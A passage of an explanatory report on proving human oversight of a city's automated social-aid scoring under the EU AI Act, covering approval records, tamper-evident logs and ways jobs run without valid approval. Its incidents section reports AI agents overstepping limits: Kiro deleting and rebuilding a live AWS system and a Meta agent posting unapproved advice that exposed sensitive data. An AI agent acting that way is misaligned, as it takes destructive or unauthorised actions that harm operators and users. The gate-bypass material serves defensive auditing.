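authority           1 December 2027 to 30 November 2028;
                    may approve, refuse and revoke alone
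training            passed 12 November 2027, valid for 24 months
request shown       saved copy, digest 77e0...c3d9
request sent        18:00:05
request opened      18:40:12
decision            18:46:31, APPROVED
approver's shift    until 19:00
options shown       approve, refuse
can still revoke    until 02:00, by web or telephone
reason              "Volume and incomes as last week. No changes."
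valid until         15 March 2028, 03:00, for one use

RUN ENTRY 2028-03-15/01
approval used       2028-03-14/01
check at start      02:00:00, all six conditions met
digest at start     9f2c...41ab
started, ended      02:00:03, 02:27:40
output              1,200 scores, digest b81d...06fe
able to stop run    on-call technician P-3310,
                    alerted only if the job fails
```

The run has its own entry so that the scheduler never has to edit a finished approval record. The entry includes the approval's number, so a regulator can find either record from the other, and the matching digests show that the job that started is the one that was approved. A regulator would also need evidence that nobody has since altered or removed entries, which requires separate technical measures.

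The record for the night the official was off sick would have no approver or decision time. It would give the result as EXPIRED at 02:00 and list everyone who received the request. That list would show whether the city had nobody on duty or three people who all ignored the message. The record of an emergency override would need the name of the person who invoked it, the justification, and the people the software notified.

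### When a record answers a question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for whether a record can establish a legal fact. The test applies to yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether an official had authority at 18:46, but not to evaluations, such as whether the scoring is fair.

Under Janssen's definition, a record answers a question if some procedure can always get the true answer from the record. For questions in the test's scope, a record can do this only if it contains both typing, which assigns the recorded events to the relevant legal category, and the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority over what and when, or which data came from which source.

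If an approvals log doesn't record whether the official could have refused a job, two different nights can produce identical entries: job submitted at 18:00, approved at 18:46, started at 02:00. The official might have been able to refuse on one night, while on the other a software fault had disabled the "refuse" button. Any procedure that reads only the log will give the same answer about whether the official could have refused, and will be wrong about one of the nights. Protecting the log against alteration does not help, because the entries are accurate on both nights.

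**Was a human able to intervene?** According to Janssen, the answer depends on whether a person had authority and a usable window for intervention at the point of decision. For the city, this means:

```
able to intervene before time T =
      somebody had authority to stop this class of job
  and that person knew, or had the means to find out, that there was a reason to
  and a working control was within reach
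  and the time left before T was longer than the time needed
```

In the sample record, whether a human could intervene depended on the time. A human was able to intervene before the job started. The request arrived at 18:00:05 and the official's shift lasted until 19:00, which left just under an hour for an ordinary review, although the job did not start for eight hours. The review took a little over six minutes, the "refuse" option was on the screen, and the official needed nobody's consent.

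A technician could have stopped the run at 02:10 but probably would not have known to, because alerts went out only when a job failed, and a job that scores the wrong file does not fail. A record that contained only "stop function: available" would have wrongly suggested that someone was in a position to intervene.

A standing approval makes this harder to answer. If the official approved the version and its limits on 1 March, the job starts on 15 March without sending anyone a request. The log would then have to show that someone with the power to revoke the approval received that night's figures in time to do so.

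**Was authority valid when used?** Janssen breaks this down into whether somebody had granted the authority, whether it covered the act, and whether it was still in force at that instant:

```
valid = granted <= time of use < earlier of (expiry, revocation)
        and the job's class is within the scope of the authority
```

The city's process uses authority twice. The official approves the job at 18:46 under authority delegated by the city, and the scheduler starts it at 02:00 under that approval. If the official had revoked the approval at 22:00, the scheduler would have had no authority to start the job, even though the official's own authority would still have been valid.

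Suppose the official transfers to the housing office on 14 March. The department head signs the removal from the role list at 17:00, with immediate effect, but the staff directory doesn't send the change to the gate until 20:00. At 18:46 the gate still finds the official on the list and accepts the approval. A log that recorded only "role check passed" would lead a regulator to conclude that the approval was valid. The city needs to record both when the revocation took effect and when the gate received it. The regulator can then see that the approval was invalid and that the cause was a late directory update, not a careless check.

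Janssen claims only that the two features are necessary. A record can have both and still be incomplete, wrongly typed or dishonest. The sample record would look the same if the official had opened the request, ignored it for six minutes and clicked "approve". Janssen also argues that a bare log may satisfy the logging duty in Article 12 and still be useless as evidence of oversight under Article 14. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act prescribes any particular format.

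The argument for necessity is nearly true by definition. Janssen assumes a log without certain information and then shows that it can't be used to answer questions that depend on that information. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the records organisations already keep contain both features. The criterion is still a useful checklist because it prompts the city to consider what each answer depends on before designing the log.

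Recording a job's legal category also seems less urgent than recording times, authority and what the official could do. If the log calls a job "social-aid-scoring" and omits the category, a lawyer can supply it two years later from the system's documentation, but nobody can work out by then whether the "refuse" button was active unless the log recorded it. The city should still include the category, since it takes only one field, but it should focus on the other records.

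Janssen has designed an experiment that could test this. Three panels of practitioners would answer the same questions about the same cases, drawn from EU enforcement actions on automated decisions. One panel would see only a log of actions, a second would also see how the events relate to each other, and a third would see the legal categories as well. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the panel with only the log did as well on questions about relations as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of July 2026, Janssen had not recruited any participants and had no results.

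### Draft standards for logging

Neither of the two standards that would give providers more detail on logging was in force as a harmonised standard by December 2026. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission published the first such reference for high-risk AI in October 2026, for a quality management standard.

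The draft European standard on logging is prEN 18229-1. In January 2026 it still covered transparency and human oversight as well (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The version that the European standards bodies issued for comment in May covers only logging (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), gives the enquiry dates for this draft as 28 May to 27 July 2026. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, on which the German standards body took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

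ISO/IEC 24970 is the international counterpart. Voting on an earlier draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June. In mid-November, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still listed the German edition as a project based on a final draft. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one refers to it and links it to the Act's requirements.

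The international draft would cover approvals at least in part. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight as triggers for logging. Human oversight here means interventions by users or operators, which would include an official's refusal. Log entries include timestamps, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user IDs. The draft prescribes no format, but an annex offers a sample data structure that the city could adapt.

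The European draft has a section on events that help deployers monitor a system, and another on recording who reviews biometric matches. It is written mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The city could use the draft's field names, but a gate in the city's scheduler would not make the software company's system conform to the standard.

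## Showing that the log is complete and unaltered

Suppose a court asks in January 2029 for the approval record of 14 March 2028. By then the record will have been on the city's own server for ten months, where several administrators could have edited it. The city may have to show that nobody has changed the record, that no other record is missing, and that the record is true. A hash chain supports the first claim and a comparison with somebody else's records supports the second, but neither provides much evidence for the third.

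### How a hash chain works

The gate can give each record a fingerprint with the same kind of hash function that produces the job digest. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the record and the fingerprint before it:

```
h(0) = a fixed starting value
h(i) = SHA-256( h(i − 1) followed by record i )
```

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a log of this kind for decisions about AI agents' actions. As with the job digest, the software first puts each record into a standard form. It also numbers the records consecutively.

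The table shows three simplified records with invented four-character fingerprints. Suppose P-1047 turns out to have had no authority on 14 March, and somebody changes the number in record 2 to the number of a colleague who had it.

| Record | Content after the change | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 March, approved by P-1047 | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| 2 | 14 March, approved by P-2210 (was P-1047) | a930 | e84d |
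| 3 | 15 March, refused by P-1047 | 27fb | 61c2 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain from the start finds that the fingerprint matches for record 1 but not for record 2. Record 3 also fails, although nobody changed it, because its fingerprint depends on that of record 2. Every later record would fail for the same reason.

Removing record 2 would also break the chain, but removing record 3 would not, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. An auditor therefore can't tell a log that has lost its newest records from one that never had them.

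### Why the city needs an outside copy

An administrator who controls the whole log can change record 2, then recalculate its fingerprint and all the later ones. A computer could do this for a year of the city's records in well under a second, and the new chain would pass every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents in biology, acknowledges this weakness in its own log, because the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it.

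The city therefore needs to store evidence of the log's contents where the administrator can't change it. The easiest way is to send the latest fingerprint and the number of records to another party, such as the city's audit office. If the administrator later rebuilds the chain, its fingerprints will no longer match the ones the audit office received. A second file on the same server gives much weaker protection. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) uses such a file for an AI agent's audit log and describes it as a local aid, not an outside anchor.

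The more often the city sends the fingerprint, the fewer entries somebody can remove unnoticed. *CATP* (2026) tested this on a log of 600 entries, with outside checkpoints after entries 200 and 400. The second checkpoint revealed a cut to 350 entries, but neither checkpoint revealed a cut to 550. On an ordinary night the city's log gains two entries, one for the approval and one for the run, so the gate can easily send a checkpoint after each entry.

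Signatures help prevent some forgeries. If the official's hardware key signs each approval, an administrator can't replace P-1047 with P-2210 without P-2210's key. The gate can also sign records with its own secret key, which prevents forgery by people who can write to the log but can't use the key. However, an administrator who runs the gate could probably make it sign anything. Signing each record also doesn't reveal whether the newest records are missing.

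### Trusted timestamps

The time in an approval record comes from the city's own clock, which an administrator can change. A time-stamping authority can confirm it independently. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, the specification known as RFC 3161, describe the procedure:

1. The gate sends the authority the newest fingerprint, preferably with a random number that it uses only once.
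2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result with a key reserved for this purpose.
3. The gate checks that the signature is valid and that the reply contains the fingerprint and random number it sent. It then stores the reply, called a token.

The authority never sees the record. It receives only the fingerprint, and the specification forbids it to examine that beyond checking its length.

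A timestamp token proves that a record existed by the time the token gives. If the official approves the job at 18:46 and the token is from 18:47, nobody can have written the approval the next morning to cover up an unapproved run. An administrator who rebuilt the chain would need new tokens and would struggle to explain why a record from March has a token from November. But whoever deletes the newest records can also delete their tokens, so the audit office should receive copies.

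If the authority's signing key leaks, nobody can trust the tokens signed with it. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities as one remedy. Signing keys also age, so the city should have old tokens timestamped again if it keeps records for many years.

For a court case, the city might pay for qualified timestamps, which come from providers that meet the requirements of eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services. According to *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a log for AI agents' actions, these timestamps create a legal presumption under eIDAS that the data are intact. An applicant's lawyer who claimed that the data had been altered would have to produce evidence.

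### Public append-only logs

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162) specifies a more open system for website certificates, using public logs to which operators should only add entries. Anyone can monitor a log and keep a full copy. The specification is experimental and covers only certificates, but Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, who wrote it, expect the mechanism to work for other data.

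These logs use a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. The software hashes each entry to get a fingerprint, hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, covers everything. To prove that one record is among the roughly 730 it produces in a year, the city has to supply at most ten other fingerprints. The court combines them with the record and checks that the result equals the root, without seeing any other night's record. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of an earlier version.

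A log that uses a Merkle tree still needs outside copies. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) uses such a tree to record AI agents' actions and notes that somebody with full control of the machine could rebuild the tree. The operator of a public log can also show different versions to different people. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users have to trust each log. They do not specify how to compare versions and leave that to other work.

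With two entries a night, the city can probably manage with a chain, timestamps and an audit office that keeps the fingerprints. A tree would be worth the effort if the city often had to disclose a single night's entries to applicants' lawyers.

### Records that never reached the log

A chain protects only the records that reach it, and faults can lose records without tampering. In one of Shaw's tests, the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Over five crashes it lost seven decisions that the software had already announced, and every chain still passed verification. With the safer setting, which writes each record to disk before confirming it, Shaw found no announced decision missing in 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash or a full disk. The city's gate should also wait until the record is on disk before telling the official that the approval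 has gone through.

A log can also lose records when several programs write to it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a log that silently lost 9.66% of its records with two programs writing and 31.32% with eight. The city's log has two writers, the gate and the scheduler, so its software must allow only one to write at a time. Shaw's system does this with a lock, which limits it to around 58 decisions a second on a laptop. That is plenty for a nightly job.

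### Matching runs with approvals

To find missing records, the city needs a list of runs from a source other than the approvals log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an AI agent's signed and chained log passes every check but lists three emails, while the mail server's log lists four. Zhao recommends checking each list against the other, since either can contain entries the other lacks.

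For the city, the comparison looks like this:

```
for each run in the scheduler's list:
    if a valid approval has the same job number and digest:  approved
    else if an emergency override has the same job number:   overridden
    else:                                                    unexplained

for each approval in the log:
    if no run has the same job number:                       unused
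```

In April 2028 the scheduler lists 30 runs. The approvals log contains 28 valid approvals, all of which match a run, and one emergency override on 9 April:

```
runs in the scheduler's list              30
runs with a valid approval               −28
runs with a recorded override             −1

---
unexplained runs                           1     (23 April)
```

The city now has to find out whether the job on 23 April ran without approval or its approval record has disappeared. In Zhao's terms, this one run refutes the claim that every run had an approval or a recorded override, but only if the approvals log is complete for that night. If a disk failure destroyed part of the log, the claim is undecidable, and the lost records are a separate finding. A checkpoint sent shortly before 02:00 would help, because it fixes which records the log contained when the job started.

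The comparison has to match individual jobs, because totals can agree by accident. Suppose the official approves the job on 5 May but a hardware fault prevents it from running, and on 6 May the job runs without approval. The totals for May would agree even though one run was unapproved. An unused approval is often harmless, as when hardware fails, so the city should look for an explanation before treating it as an error.

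*Decision Records* (2026), an individual's IETF draft without official status, explains that a log can't show that somebody withheld permission if it gains an entry only when something happens. Comparing the log with the list of runs wouldn't reveal a missing refusal, because a refused job never runs. The city should therefore also compare the log with the jobs submitted at 18:00. If there were 31 submissions and 29 runs in a month, the log should show what happened to the other two jobs, for example a refusal and an expiry.

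An administrator who can delete entries from both the scheduler and the approvals log can hide a run, because the two records will still match. If the city rents its machines, the hosting company's bill is a better source than the scheduler's list, because the city's staff can't alter it. At about 27.6 minutes each, 30 runs take 13.8 hours. A bill for 14.3 hours would suggest a 31st run missing from the scheduler's list, although a retry or a slow night could also explain the difference. If the city owns its machines, it could check when new scores arrived in the case handlers' system, provided a different team runs that system.

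Somebody outside the IT team should do the comparison at least monthly, while people still remember the nights it covers. A check that has never found anything may not work, so that person should also occasionally remove a record from a copy of the log and see whether the comparison detects the gap. Shaw checked the test software in a similar way for the same reason.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

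The city may not keep officials' personal data forever, but a hash chain treats a lawful deletion like any other change. If the city erased P-1047 from record 2, nobody could recalculate that record's fingerprint. The gate can avoid this by hashing the personal data separately from the start:

```
p(i) = SHA-256( random value followed by the personal data )
h(i) = SHA-256( h(i − 1) followed by p(i) and the rest of record i )
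```

When the retention period ends, the city deletes the personal data and the random value but keeps `p(i)`. The chain still passes verification, because calculating `h(i)` requires only `p(i)` and the rest of the record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format for AI agents, calls the emptied record a tombstone.

The random value must be long, and the city must delete it too. A four-digit personnel number has only 10,000 possible values. If it were hashed without the random value, anyone could hash all of them in a fraction of a second and find the one that matches the stored fingerprint.

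After the deletion, the city can still show that a record existed, but not who approved the job. If a court file contains a copy of the personal data and the random value, `p(i)` can be used to confirm that the copy is genuine, but then the data still exist. Backups and full copies at the audit office need the same deletion, which is a good reason to send only fingerprints outside. If only one official approved jobs that spring, colleagues can still work out who it was.

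An administrator could also delete an awkward record early. The log should therefore record the date of each deletion, the rule that required it and the person who authorised it. An auditor can then check that no record was deleted before its retention period ended. The city should finish comparing runs with approvals before it deletes any records, because afterwards nobody can check whether the approver had the necessary authority.

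If the log already uses the simpler formula, the city can delete the oldest records as a block and keep the fingerprint of the last deleted record as the new starting value. It would then have to keep the records from any night still in dispute separately, with an outside timestamp to show that they are old.

### False and careless approvals

A hash chain protects whatever the software writes, including false entries. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its own log during 28 runs. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the AI model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

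Dai and colleagues also kept a second log of the exchanges between that software and the model, outside the software's control. In a separate test, comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The city can detect some false approvals with a similar comparison. If the approvals log shows P-1047 approving a job at 18:46 but the staff login system shows no login by that person all evening, the city should find out who approved it.

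A second log cannot show whether an official thought about the decision. The chain protects the record of a two-second approval as well as that of a careful one. But it also protects the recorded times, so nobody can later change two seconds to six minutes.

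## How jobs run without a valid approval

The city compared job runs with approvals for April 2028 and found one run it could not explain, on 23 April. A job can run without a valid approval for many reasons, and a comparison like this misses some of these runs because the log contains an approval that looks valid. Sorting the runs by cause helps because each cause leaves different traces and needs a different fix.

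| Cause | How the job gets to run | Does the monthly comparison find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | It starts somewhere the gate does not check | Only if the list of runs includes that place |
| Configuration | A setting lets it through | Yes, unless the setting also creates an approval |
| Privilege | An administrator skips or removes the check | Yes, unless the administrator can also edit the list of runs |
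| Identity | The wrong person, or a program, gives the approval | Usually not |
| Change | The job changes after the approval | Only if the digest covers what changed |
| Scope | A standing approval outlives its reason | No |

Few of these gaps need an attacker. Many are documented features of the software, as in Kubernetes. GitHub, a platform where developers store code and run automated jobs, also has such features. Its customers can define an "environment", such as their live system, and require a reviewer to approve any job that refers to it.

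### Coverage

According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the protection rules apply only to jobs that reference the environment. A second workflow that runs the same scoring model can leave out the environment, just as an Airflow workflow can leave out an optional approval step. The city has the same problem if its statistics team runs the model from another scheduler, or if a technician starts it by hand for a test. Unapproved work can also start inside an approved job. An official might approve a monthly statistics job without knowing that one of its steps calls the scoring model.

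A software upgrade can also reduce a check's coverage. In an example from Kubernetes, an administrator registered a check on Deployments, a common type of workload, under an old version of the programming interface. When Kubernetes removed that version, the check stopped applying to new Deployments, although nobody had edited it.

In these cases, the scheduler's list and the approvals log can both look correct. An auditor would have to start from records of data access, such as a database log showing that somebody read 1,200 applications at 14:20, when no job was due.

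The best fix, as with Google's certificates, is to withhold the data from unapproved jobs. On GitHub, a job cannot read an environment's secrets, such as a database password, until a reviewer has approved it, and a workflow that never mentions the environment doesn't get the password. The protection is weaker on an organisation's own machines, where GitHub does not run workflows in isolated containers. For work inside an approved job, Surapani and colleagues recommend checking each action when it happens instead of granting a broad credential at the start. The statistics job would then have a password for monthly totals but not for individual applications.

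### Configuration

A gate can also release a job because of a setting. If an administrator sets a Kubernetes webhook's failure policy to "Ignore", requests go through when the webhook fails. Kubernetes counts rejected requests, separating refusals from technical failures, but the count doesn't include requests that got through. An auditor would have to look for webhook errors in the API server's log. Styra, a vendor of policy software, says these errors appear there when the server cannot reach the policy service. An error just before 02:00 and a job start just after it would be strong evidence that the job was released this way. Setting the policy to "Fail" fixes the problem.

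Exemptions are harder to avoid. Kubernetes lets administrators exempt whole namespaces, which are named divisions of a cluster, and there can be good reasons to do so. Kubernetes' *KEP-3716*, a design proposal, notes that webhooks can interfere with the components that a hosting company manages on its customers' clusters. But if the city exempts a "maintenance" namespace where its technicians can run the scoring model, the exemption also covers scoring jobs. An auditor would compare the list of exemptions with the list of people who can start jobs under each one. The city should exempt individual system accounts where it can, and give every exemption an owner and an end date.

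An approval gate treats silence as consent if it starts the job when nobody has objected by the deadline. Airflow's "Approve" default has this effect. GitHub's wait timer delays a job for up to 30 days, then lets it proceed if no other rule holds it. If the city set the timer to eight hours and called this a review period, the job would run every night whether or not anybody had reviewed it. An auditor would see runs with no approver, or a series of approvals all timestamped exactly at the deadline. Letting unanswered requests expire without starting the job fixes this.

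On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, an organisation can require reviewers only for public repositories. A city that keeps its scoring code in a private repository on one of these plans therefore can't set a reviewer rule, even if its written procedure requires approval.

Jobs can also run without a valid approval when a system restarts. The Kubernetes API server can begin accepting requests before its policies are active, and this gap can be significant after a restore from backup (Kubernetes, 2026). An auditor would compare the time of each restart with the time the policies became active.

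### Privilege

Administrators can often skip the check. GitHub (2023) introduced a bypass called "break glass", which administrators have by default unless the organisation switches it off for an environment. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, an administrator chooses the environments and enters a reason. The bypass works only on jobs that are already waiting, and it starts all of them in the chosen environments. If payroll and social-aid scoring shared an environment, bypassing the check for an urgent payroll job would also start any waiting scoring job, so scoring should have its own environment.

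A user with sufficient privileges can also delete the check. According to the Kubernetes documentation, webhooks and policies created in the usual way do not apply to changes in their own configuration, because a faulty check could otherwise block its own repair. The user may have restored the check by the time an auditor looks, but the audit log or the creation date can reveal the deletion. For example, if the city introduced a rule in January, a creation date in April suggests that someone deleted and recreated it.

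Kubernetes 1.36 addresses both this and the gap at start-up by letting administrators keep policies as files on the API server's disk. The server loads them before it accepts requests, does not start if one is invalid, and can use them to protect other policies from deletion. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists the feature as an early version that is off by default. Each API server loads its own files, so if the city has several, an auditor can compare the published hashes to find one whose files differ. Anyone who can edit the files can still change the policy, so the people who run the scoring job should not have that access.

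### Identity

With an identity gap, the log contains an approval, but not from the person whose decision the city needs. The simplest case is self-approval. Until GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option to prevent it, a required reviewer could start a job and then approve it. The option still has to be switched on, and it applies only to the person who started the run, presumably not to somebody who edited the job's settings. GitHub also lets an organisation list up to six reviewers or teams but requires approval from only one of them, so the list doesn't show that more than one person looked at the job.

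Shared accounts leave traces that are harder to spot. An auditor might find that an official approved a job while on holiday, or that one account approved jobs from two buildings within five minutes. A personal hardware key makes sharing harder, although a colleague can still use the key if its owner lends it and reveals the PIN.

A service account can answer an approval request through a programming interface in place of a person. Apache Airflow describes a setup for local tests in which an AI agent asks a person for a decision and then submits the answer. In live operation, the agent's submission would be the city's only evidence that the official agreed. GitHub also lets outside services give automated approvals through custom rules, a feature still in preview. Such a service can confirm that the input file is complete, but its answer should not count as a human approval.

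An auditor would look for approvals that arrive at the same minute every evening or have no matching login. To prevent such approvals, the gate could accept only decisions signed with the official's own key and record automated checks under a different heading.

### Change

A job can run without a valid approval if something the job digest leaves out changes after the job is approved. Suppose the scoring model uses a table of local rents stored on another server. If somebody updates the table at 22:00, the digest stays the same and the gate releases a job that will produce different scores. A model that the city reaches over the internet is a harder case, because the company that runs it may replace it without changing its name.

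A similar gap can arise from when a check runs. A Kubernetes webhook checks only the operations its administrator lists, such as creating or updating an object, so a webhook that checks only creation misses later edits.

If the digest doesn't cover what changed, an auditor may notice only the effects, such as an average score that rises from 54 to 61 overnight with no recorded change to the job. The city can close most of these gaps by copying every input into one place before it computes the digest. If another company hosts the model, the city needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version. If that company won't offer one, the approval record should state that the digest does not cover the model.

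### Scope

Suppose energy prices rise in January 2028 and the city adds a second scoring run at noon to deal with the backlog. The official gives the noon run a standing approval until the end of the year. The backlog is gone by March, but the run can continue through December because the approval still meets all six conditions.

Rules based on names can likewise stay in force after the reason for them has gone. GitHub lets an organisation restrict jobs to code branches whose names match a pattern such as `releases/*`. The rule also admits a matching branch created next year for a purpose the rule's writer didn't foresee.

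An auditor can't find this gap by checking records against each other. Somebody has to read the reason for the approval and ask whether it still applies, so the record must state one. Software can test a reason like "second run while more than 2,000 applications are waiting" every day, but a reason like "operational needs" never stops being true. The city should write testable reasons into the approval's limits and have the official renew monthly any approval given for other reasons.

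### Two incidents with AI agents

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to the Financial Times, which reported it in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

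Amazon blames the outage on user error rather than AI. It cites a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The company says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which tracks cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro prompts for authorisation by default. The newspaper reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that this one affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

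The dispute about the AI matters little for an approval gate, because both accounts describe permissions that were too broad, which is a privilege gap. Kiro's request for authorisation would not have closed this gap, because it goes to the engineer using the tool, which is self-approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, but The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The rule should cover agents, and the peer should be someone other than the engineer whose permissions the agent uses.

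In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without approval, according to The Information. A second employee followed its advice. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that, for nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data. Meta confirmed the incident, which it had given its second-highest severity rating, and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

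A gate on the agent's actions might not have prevented this, since a forum post looks harmless and many rules would release it automatically. The harm came when a person acted on the post. Requiring a second approval for any change that opens sensitive data could have stopped it, whether the idea came from an agent or a colleague. If a city technician submits a job that an agent suggested, the gate should hold it like any other job.

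### When an emergency override is better than none

People can still run urgent jobs when a gate has no override, by switching off the whole gate. If nobody can reach the approver at 01:30 and payments depend on the scores, a technician may well do this, and may forget to switch the gate back on. An override limits the exception to one job and records who made it. Kubernetes also provides a fallback for policies that nobody can delete through the API, by letting an administrator correct a faulty one on disk.

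The danger is that an easy override replaces the approval. If it takes one click, staff will use it whenever the official is slow to answer. Article 14 has no rule for overriding an approval gate, so the city has to write its own, for example:

```
override allowed =
      no approver or deputy can be reached, or the gate has failed
  and nobody has refused this job
  and waiting for a normal approval would cause serious harm
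  and case handlers cannot prevent that harm without the scores
```

The second condition stops a manager from using the override to reverse a refusal. If the official refused the job because the incomes were wrong, a manager who still wants the scores should have to get the file corrected and request approval again. The last two conditions rule out an override on most nights.

An override does not suspend the city's legal duties. If the software company's instructions require an official to approve every run, the city should get the company to add an emergency procedure to those instructions before an emergency happens. The two-person check for biometric identification has no general exception for emergencies, so the override should not bypass it.

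The scoring job's results can wait a few hours, unlike those of most emergency work. The city can let the job run and keep the scores in the holding area until an official releases them. The override may then cause an unnecessary run, but it won't affect any applicant before someone has looked at the scores.

The record for the override on 9 April 2028 might look like this:

```
OVERRIDE RECORD 2028-04-09/01
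job                 94197, social-aid-scoring
job digest          c07e...12b4
why no approval     P-1047 did not answer at 23:10 or 01:15;
                    telephone number of deputy out of date
invoked by          P-2001, duty manager, 01:41
carried out by      P-3310, on-call technician
reason              "Backlog before Easter."
covers              this job only, until 03:00
notified            head of benefits office, data protection officer
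results             held until review

REVIEW              10 April, 08:30, by P-1180
emergency           not justified
job                 ran as recorded, input file correct
scores              released to case handlers
follow-up           correct the deputy's telephone number
```

Somebody who neither submitted the job nor invoked the override should review it on the next working day. In this case, 9 April was a Sunday and the office was closed. An approval that evening would have produced scores in time for Monday. The duty manager acted openly and did no harm, but there was no real emergency. The review needs its own log entry, or nobody could later tell a justified override from one that nobody examined. If "no answer" appears as the reason several times in a few months, the city needs more deputies.

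### An audit of the city's April runs

In May 2028 the city's audit office examines April, with one test for each cause.

| Cause | What the auditors check | What they find | What the city changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Database reads against the list of runs | A technician ran the model by hand on 12 April, with real applications | The database accepts only the gate's credential |
| Configuration | Restarts and changes to settings | On 23 April the gate's rule was missing from 01:40 to 02:10, after a restore from backup | The scheduler starts no job until the rule is active |
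| Privilege | Who can override, and who did | Seven people can; one did, on 9 April | Only the two duty managers keep the right |
| Identity | Approvals against logins and leave | P-1047 was on leave on 18 April; the deputy had borrowed the key | The deputy gets a key |
| Change | Everything the job reads against the contents of the digest | The digest leaves out the table of rents, which did not change in April | The digest includes the table |
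| Scope | The reason for each standing approval | The approval for a noon run is still open, though nobody used it in April | The official revokes it |

The restore from backup explains the run on 23 April. The auditors also found two problems that the monthly comparison missed. The manual run on 12 April was not in the scheduler's list, and the run on 19 April had an approval with the right digest but from the wrong person. Of the 31 runs, 27 had a valid approval, one had an override and three had neither.

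The scores may still have been correct. The technician deleted those from 12 April before any case handler saw them, but case handlers used those from 19 and 23 April. The city should now ask an official to check the input files for those two dates. If either file contains an error, the city should reopen the decisions that relied on it.

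## How far an approval gate meets Article 14

Even if the city fixed everything its auditors found and all 30 runs in June 2028 had a valid approval, it would meet only part of Article 14. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system for as long as it is in use, and the gate acts only before a job starts.

### The gate and the five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do.

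| Ability | What the gate contributes | What the city still needs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | An occasion to show the approver tonight's input and the model's known weaknesses | Monitoring during and after the run |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing by itself | Training, and tests with planted errors |
| (c) Interpret the output | Last night's results, if the request includes them | An explanation of the scores for case handlers |
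| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The power to refuse a run | A way to override one score and undo its effects |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Nothing once the job has started | A stop control that leaves everything in a safe state |

The gate directly supports the decision not to use the system. If the official refuses the job at 18:46, the city has no scores that night. A cancel button would also let the official stop the job, but the job would run if nobody was there to press it.

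How well the gate meets (a) to (c) depends on the request and the approver's training. Suppose the software company warns in its instructions that the model makes twice as many errors with self-employed applicants. If the request reads "1,200 applications, all checks passed", the official can't use that knowledge. If it reads "310 self-employed applicants, usually about 90", the official has a reason to refuse the run or warn the case handlers, but needs training to recognise it.

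The gate can even add to automation bias. An official who sees that the software has checked the digest and the input limits may assume somebody has checked the scoring too. Case handlers may trust the scores more because an official approved the run, although that official never saw them. The case handlers' screen should show that the approval did not cover the results.

### Stopping a job that is already running

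OpenAI uses both advance approval and a central stop control on its own models. It did not design them for Article 14, but they show why an organisation may need both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These reviews resemble the city's gate, except that each covers a whole stage rather than a single run.

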